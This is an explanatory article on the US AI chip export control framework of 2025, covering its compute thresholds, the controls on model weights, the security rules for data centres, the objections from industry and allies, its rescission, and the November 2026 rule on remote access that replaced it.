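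Operations used in later training, such as fine-tuning, also counted towards the threshold. If a developer spent more than a tenth of its training operations on unpublished text generated by another closed model, it had to add the operations used to generate that text and to train the other model. This stopped developers from staying under the threshold by training a smaller model on a larger one's answers.

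Exporting controlled weights to any country required a licence, and BIS applied a presumption of denial to companies headquartered outside the first group. An exception allowed exports without a licence to companies from the first group, both at home and at their secure facilities in the middle group. An American developer could store its model in an American company's data centre in Brazil, but generally not in a Brazilian company's, even if BIS had approved that company to hold 60,000 chips. Brazilians could still use the model over the internet, because the framework put no new restrictions on that.

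A new foreign direct product rule extended the control to models trained outside the United States on chips covered by US export rules. If a Brazilian company trained a model above the threshold on H100s, it would need a US licence to send the weights abroad, even if no American had worked on it.

The control on weights was also BIS's main way of regulating rented computing. If an American cloud provider trained a model above the threshold for a customer whose parent company was outside the first group, BIS told the provider to ask whether the customer planned to export the weights. If so, the provider or the customer had to apply for a licence. A Chinese company could still rent chips for smaller models without falling under this control.

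### Open-weight models

BIS exempted open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations and judged that the benefits of open models to researchers and small companies currently outweighed the risks. The exemption also covered models that developers fine-tuned from open ones and kept private, if the additional training stayed within 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent, whichever was higher. The explanation printed with the regulation gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25.

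Under the exemption, a developer that could not get a licence to send its model weights to a single company in Brazil could still lawfully publish them worldwide, including in China. Commercial developers had good reasons not to give away their best models, but the rule did not stop them from doing so.

BIS also said it would not control closed models that were less powerful than the best open one, since nobody would bother to steal them. The regulation, however, exempted a closed model only if its training took fewer operations than someone would need, using the most efficient published methods, to match the best open model. If matching that model took 3 × 10^25 operations, a closed model of the same ability trained with 2 × 10^26 would still be controlled, although anyone could download an equally powerful open model.

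### What the threshold could miss

The Bureau of Industry and Security called the number of training operations a reasonable proxy for a model's abilities and said it would consider better measures as they appeared. The proxy becomes less reliable as training methods improve, because a developer who gets the same abilities from half the operations can avoid the controls with a model that is no safer. The count also leaves out the computing a model uses after training to reason at length before answering, so two models with the same count could differ widely in ability.

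The threshold was not closely matched to the chip caps either. A cluster of 50,000 H100s running at 40 percent of peak 16-bit speed performs about 2 × 10^19 operations a second and would reach 10^26 operations in about 58 days. A middle-group country could therefore train a model over the threshold in two months if it put its whole national allocation into one cluster. With 1,700 H100s, the limit for small orders, the same training would take nearly five years. BIS barred approved operators from training such models in the middle group without permission, but it wrote no similar ban for buyers with ordinary licences, though it could have attached one to each licence.

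### Security conditions and deadlines

A company that wanted to store controlled weights in a middle-group country had to meet three sets of standards, which also applied to approved operators' data centres. The first was based on FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest standard for cloud services that handle unclassified data. An outside assessor had to certify compliance every year. The server area could not have windows, and the site needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an alarm system with a response within 15 minutes.

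The second set dealt with theft over a network. The company had to keep the weights on machines that no other organisation used and limit how fast data could leave through each connection to them. If the limit was high enough for someone to copy out the weights within six months, the connection could offer only a narrow set of functions, such as answering questions. For one terabyte of weights, that threshold is about 63 kilobytes a second. The third set covered staff. Former employees of the governments, militaries or intelligence services of China and other arms-embargoed countries could not enter the data centre unescorted, and the company needed a programme for detecting insider threats.

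BIS gave companies until 15 January 2026 to meet these standards and until 15 May 2025 to comply with nearly everything else, though it enforced neither deadline. Until the May deadline, a buyer in Brazil could still import H100s without a licence, which created another counting problem. BIS said it would count exports against the national allocation from 13 January, but it planned to do so by adding up licences, which these shipments would not have.

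## Raimondo's defence, the objections, and the framework's repeal

With a week left in office, Raimondo presented the framework on a press call. She said it was meant to keep the most advanced AI "out of the hands of our foreign adversaries" while sharing its benefits with partner countries. In *Biden admin to announce AI rule to 'enhance' national security*, Stoddart (2025) reported that she described three parts: controls on chips, controls on closed model weights, and security conditions for large clusters. She wanted "ordinary commercial business in AI to continue uninterrupted", according to The Washington Times (2025), and pointed out that the rule exempted gaming chips and chips being sent for packaging or testing.

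"This is very hard, and no rule is perfect," Raimondo said, as quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *US Officials Defend New AI Chip Controls, Say Trump Could Make Changes*. The public had 120 days to comment, at least twice as long as usual, and she fully expected the Trump administration to make changes as a result. But comments were due on 15 May 2025, the day companies had to start complying with most of the rule. To amend it before companies had to comply, BIS would have had to act on early comments or postpone the compliance date.

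Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave more of the strategic argument on the same call. He said leading developers expected AI to surpass people soon in fields such as physics and biology, and he wanted the infrastructure for training it in America or allied countries so that it would not move offshore as chip and battery production had. Another official estimated that American models were six to 18 months ahead of Chinese ones, and said buyers, including Chinese ones, would stockpile chips if the administration delayed the rule. The worry about stockpiling was reasonable, but BIS then gave buyers in most countries four months to order chips before they needed the new licences.

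### "A fool's errand"

Three weeks earlier, Raimondo had sounded doubtful about export controls in general. "Trying to hold China back is a fool's errand," she told the Wall Street Journal. She said the CHIPS Act, which provides $53 billion for American chip manufacturing and research, "matters more than export controls". In *Raimondo*, Ward and Fitch (2024) also reported her view that efforts to restrict China's access to technology had not held back its progress.

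She had been more moderate at the Reagan National Defense Forum on 7 December. Breaking Defense's *Trump’s threat to abandon CHIPS Act ‘horrific idea’ Raimondo says* (2024) quotes her as saying, "Holding China back matters. But it's just a speed bump." She argued that the United States would win by going faster, which meant investing in its own companies, infrastructure and workers. She was defending the CHIPS Act against Trump's threat to abandon it, which may explain why she ranked the act so far above the controls.

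The speed-bump argument is consistent with the framework, since a modest delay to China is worth having if the American lead is only six to 18 months. Besides slowing China, the framework was meant to keep the largest clusters in the United States, much as the CHIPS Act does for factories. Her reported view that controls had not held China back is harder to reconcile with a large new set of them. It also conflicts with her April 2024 statement to CBS News that the quality of Huawei's chip proved the controls were working. Under Secretary Alan Estevez, who ran BIS for her, said the day after the framework came out that the controls were making China's path "more difficult".

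Her comparison with the CHIPS Act is hard to test because the two policies address different problems. The Act responded to American dependence on Taiwan, where, Raimondo said, all the leading-edge chips the United States bought were made. A new American factory would reduce that dependence but would not stop a Chinese company from renting H100s in Malaysia. The costs also fall on different groups. The government had allocated $35 billion under the Act by December 2024, while BIS had a budget of about $200 million a year. Companies bear most of the cost of export controls through lost sales, and they need that revenue to "run faster", as Raimondo urged them to do.

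### Industry's objections

Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president of government affairs, responded with a statement that called the framework a "regulatory morass" that would weaken American competitiveness and praised the first Trump administration's approach to AI. *Nvidia lashes out at Biden's last-minute export controls on AI chips* (Goldman, 2025) describes the statement as unusually blunt for a company that had mostly left public arguments to its trade associations. In December, when Wired asked about the new controls on chipmaking equipment, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said only that "interactions with the administration have been great". The difference makes commercial sense, because the December rules mainly hurt Nvidia's Chinese competitors, while the framework would have capped Nvidia's own sales to most of the world.

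Finkle said the administration had drafted the rule "in secret and without proper legislative review". Raimondo replied that her department had "taken pains" to consult companies and lawmakers, and Sullivan said that agencies had met repeatedly over eight months and considered the private sector's views each time. The Semiconductor Industry Association still complained that the rule lacked "any meaningful input from industry". Both sides could be right, because officials can listen to companies for months without showing them the planned caps. The complaint about legislative review is weaker, because Congress allowed BIS to issue such rules without advance notice and comment in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Trump administration later used the same power for its own chip rules.

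Nvidia also objected that the framework covered technology "already widely available in mainstream gaming PCs". Raimondo answered this well by noting that the rule exempted even gaming chips nearly as capable as AI chips. A source at Nvidia made a better version of the argument to The National, a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The source said the framework would make it harder for countries like the UAE to build computing capacity for health care, scientific research and other work unrelated to frontier models. An H100 in a hospital would indeed have counted against a country's cap just like one in a training cluster. The White House said the exception for orders of up to about 1,700 chips covered the "overwhelming majority" of orders. But a few very large orders can account for most of the chips, so the share of orders covered doesn't show how much of the trade would have escaped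 the caps.

The objection with the highest stakes was that buyers would turn to America's rivals. The Semiconductor Industry Association warned of "ceding strategic markets to our competitors". Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington technology policy group, argued that pressing countries to choose between the United States and China could strengthen China's position. Asked whether the controls would speed up China's efforts to replace American technology, Estevez said that China had begun those efforts before the controls and would continue them anyway. His answer does not show whether a buyer in Brazil would switch to Huawei. Huawei had few advanced chips to spare in early 2025, so a large switch was unlikely at first, but it would have become easier as Chinese production grew.

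Later events in China offer some evidence, though it is only loosely relevant. In May 2025 Huang called the curbs on sales to China a "failure" and warned that American companies would lose the market to Huawei. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that domestic chips had taken over the Chinese market by the time Nvidia's H200s first reached ByteDance and Tencent in August 2026. But Beijing was restricting imports too, so American controls were not the only reason for Nvidia's losses. Governments in the framework's middle group had no comparable policy of replacing American chips.

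Cloud companies had a separate complaint. Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at Oracle, said the government was imposing "draconian new regulations" on a largely unregulated commercial cloud business. He feared the rule would be among the most destructive ever to hit American technology. Sullivan answered that the rule gave other countries reasons to use "trusted vendors", including American ones. To become a trusted vendor, a company like Oracle would have had to accept security audits and a limit on how much of its computing power it could place in any one country.

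### Allies on the wrong side of the line

The framework's list of 18 allies included ten of the European Union's 27 member states. The other 17, including Poland, were in the capped group, as were Switzerland, Israel and Mexico. A German company could import any number of H100s to Frankfurt, but to put a large cluster in Warsaw it would have needed a licence that counted against Poland's allocation, or approval as a data centre operator. The framework thus created a trade barrier inside the EU's single market.

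Two members of the European Commission, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, objected in a joint statement on 13 January 2025. They said the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and that selling it chips without limits was in America's interest. BIS had chosen the 18 allies partly for their record in preventing diversion, but it gave countries outside the list the same default cap whatever their record. A government could negotiate to double its cap, but Poland would still have faced a limit that Germany did not.

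### Supporters

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, supported the framework in its comments to BIS in April 2025. It wanted some parts to be stricter, including a lower limit on orders without a licence, because it thought smugglers could exploit the existing one. It also asked BIS to let middle-group countries with secure data centres have more chips. Anthropic buys computing power and does not sell chips, so the caps would have cost it much less than they would have cost Nvidia.

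On the January press call, an official called the controls "bipartisan" because Republicans, including the chair of the House Select Committee on China, had asked for tighter restrictions on AI chip exports. But a politician could support keeping chips from China without wanting to cap sales to countries such as Poland, and the new administration soon took roughly that position.

### Rescission without repeal

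Raimondo had expected her successors to amend the framework in response to comments. Instead, BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the framework and would not enforce it. The comment period ended two days later, when most of the rule's requirements were due to apply.

Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, said the framework had created "GPU haves and GPU have-nots" (GPUs are the type of chip Nvidia sells). TTNews' *Trump Team Resists Nvidia, Upholds AI Export Curbs to China* quotes him as saying that the administration wanted the rest of the world to use American chips and models but remained concerned about chips inside China. Earlier in 2025, the administration had restricted Nvidia's H20 chip, which the Biden rules had allowed, and Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion.

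Instead of capping chip exports to most of the world, the administration made deals with individual countries. Krishnan pointed to new projects in Saudi Arabia and the UAE, where he said American companies would run most of the chips. The framework would also have favoured American operators in the middle group, though within limits. A rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) put into effect on 10 July 2026 lets the UAE government and approved companies get advanced chips without a licence. The framework's default allocation for the UAE was about 50,000 H100s.

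The administration also became more willing to allow chip sales to China. In January 2026 it ended the presumption of denial for chips like the H200 and began to review applications case by case. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets the conditions. A seller must show that exports to China will not delay American customers' orders, and its shipments of a chip to China and Macau cannot exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must also test a sample from each shipment.

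The new policy applies only to exports from the United States, so a chip made in Taiwan has to pass through America on its way to China. It also excludes Chinese companies' operations in other countries, and BIS still presumes it will refuse them licences. As a result, a Chinese company had a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Singapore, although American officials would find the Shanghai one harder to inspect.

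### The May 2026 guidance

BIS had stopped enforcing the framework but had not removed it from the regulations, which caused a problem with an older control. Since November 2023, companies headquartered in China had needed a licence for advanced chips even at their foreign subsidiaries. In the framework, BIS moved this requirement, for the most powerful chips, into the new worldwide licence requirement, which it later announced it would not enforce. An exporter could reasonably ask whether a Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany still needed a licence for H100s.

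BIS answered on Sunday 31 May 2026, in what Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), lawyers at Holland & Knight, called "a rare weekend release". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explained that the older requirement still applied because it predated the framework. Officials had suspended the worldwide requirement only for buyers with neither a headquarters nor an ultimate parent company in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. For the time being, genuine data centre operators could keep using the chips they already had.

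### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally repealed the framework on 19 November 2026 in another interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). BIS normally writes its own rules, but according to its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), this one was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

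The rule removed most of the framework, including the control on model weights. Morrison Foerster pointed out that it kept both the exception that lets manufacturers import chips to develop, build or store products and the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

BIS also introduced new controls, one of which closes most of the rental gap. BIS had concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Sellers now need a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries. Computing for commercial recommender systems, such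 as those of online shops and social media, is exempt.

Another control requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick found that these countries had a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). He can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Companies with American headquarters or parents don't need these licences if the seller meets reporting requirements. BIS also made it harder for some foreign chip designers to show that the chips they order from factories fall outside the controls.

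The table compares the new rule with the framework as BIS would have enforced it. In the first three cases, the buyer has no Chinese owner or customers.

| Case | Framework | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Brazilian company orders 1,000 H100s | No licence (small order) | Licence |
| American company sends 60,000 H100s to its data centre in Brazil | Special approval, or a larger allocation for Brazil | No licence, but reporting |
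| Polish company orders 60,000 H100s for use in Poland | Special approval, or a larger allocation for Poland | No licence |
| Japanese data centre buys 1,000 H100s to rent to a Chinese company | No licence, unless for training a model above the weights threshold | Licence, unless for a commercial recommender system |

The November rule is therefore stricter than the framework for local companies in five countries, even when they want only a few chips, and much looser for most of the countries that the framework would have capped. It also favours American cloud companies more. The framework would have let an approved American operator place at most 7 percent of its computing power in Brazil, while the new rule lets it send chips there without a licence. The Biden administration offered larger allocations to foreign governments that promised to protect the chips, while the Trump administration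 threatened those that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system.

### The 12 million TPP threshold

At about 15,800 TPP for each H100, the data centre threshold works out at:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

That is less than half the framework's limit for small orders and about 1.5 percent of its default national allocation. But the framework counted the chips that a buyer or country received, while the new threshold counts only the computing power that a data centre provides to companies from China and other embargoed countries. A data centre with 100,000 H100s stays below the threshold if it rents 700 to Chinese companies, but one with only 1,000 exceeds it if it rents them all to such companies.

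At 40 percent of peak speed, 760 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the framework's threshold for controlling a model's weights. BIS has therefore set the limit far below what a Chinese company would need to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. If a company rents 700 chips from each of several data centres, BIS adds the computing power together if the data centres are networked to work as one. Without those links, the chips would be of little use for training a single large model, though they could still run many copies of a finished one.

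Like the earlier controls, the rule depends on what sellers know about their customers' customers. Nvidia had begun to restrict rentals before the rule came out. On 9 November, Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that Nvidia was setting its cloud partners a quota of 51 percent non-Chinese use. A partner with 10,000 H100s could meet that quota and still rent 4,900 to Chinese companies, more than six times the new threshold. Data centres already over the threshold when the rule took effect must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue the service. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January.
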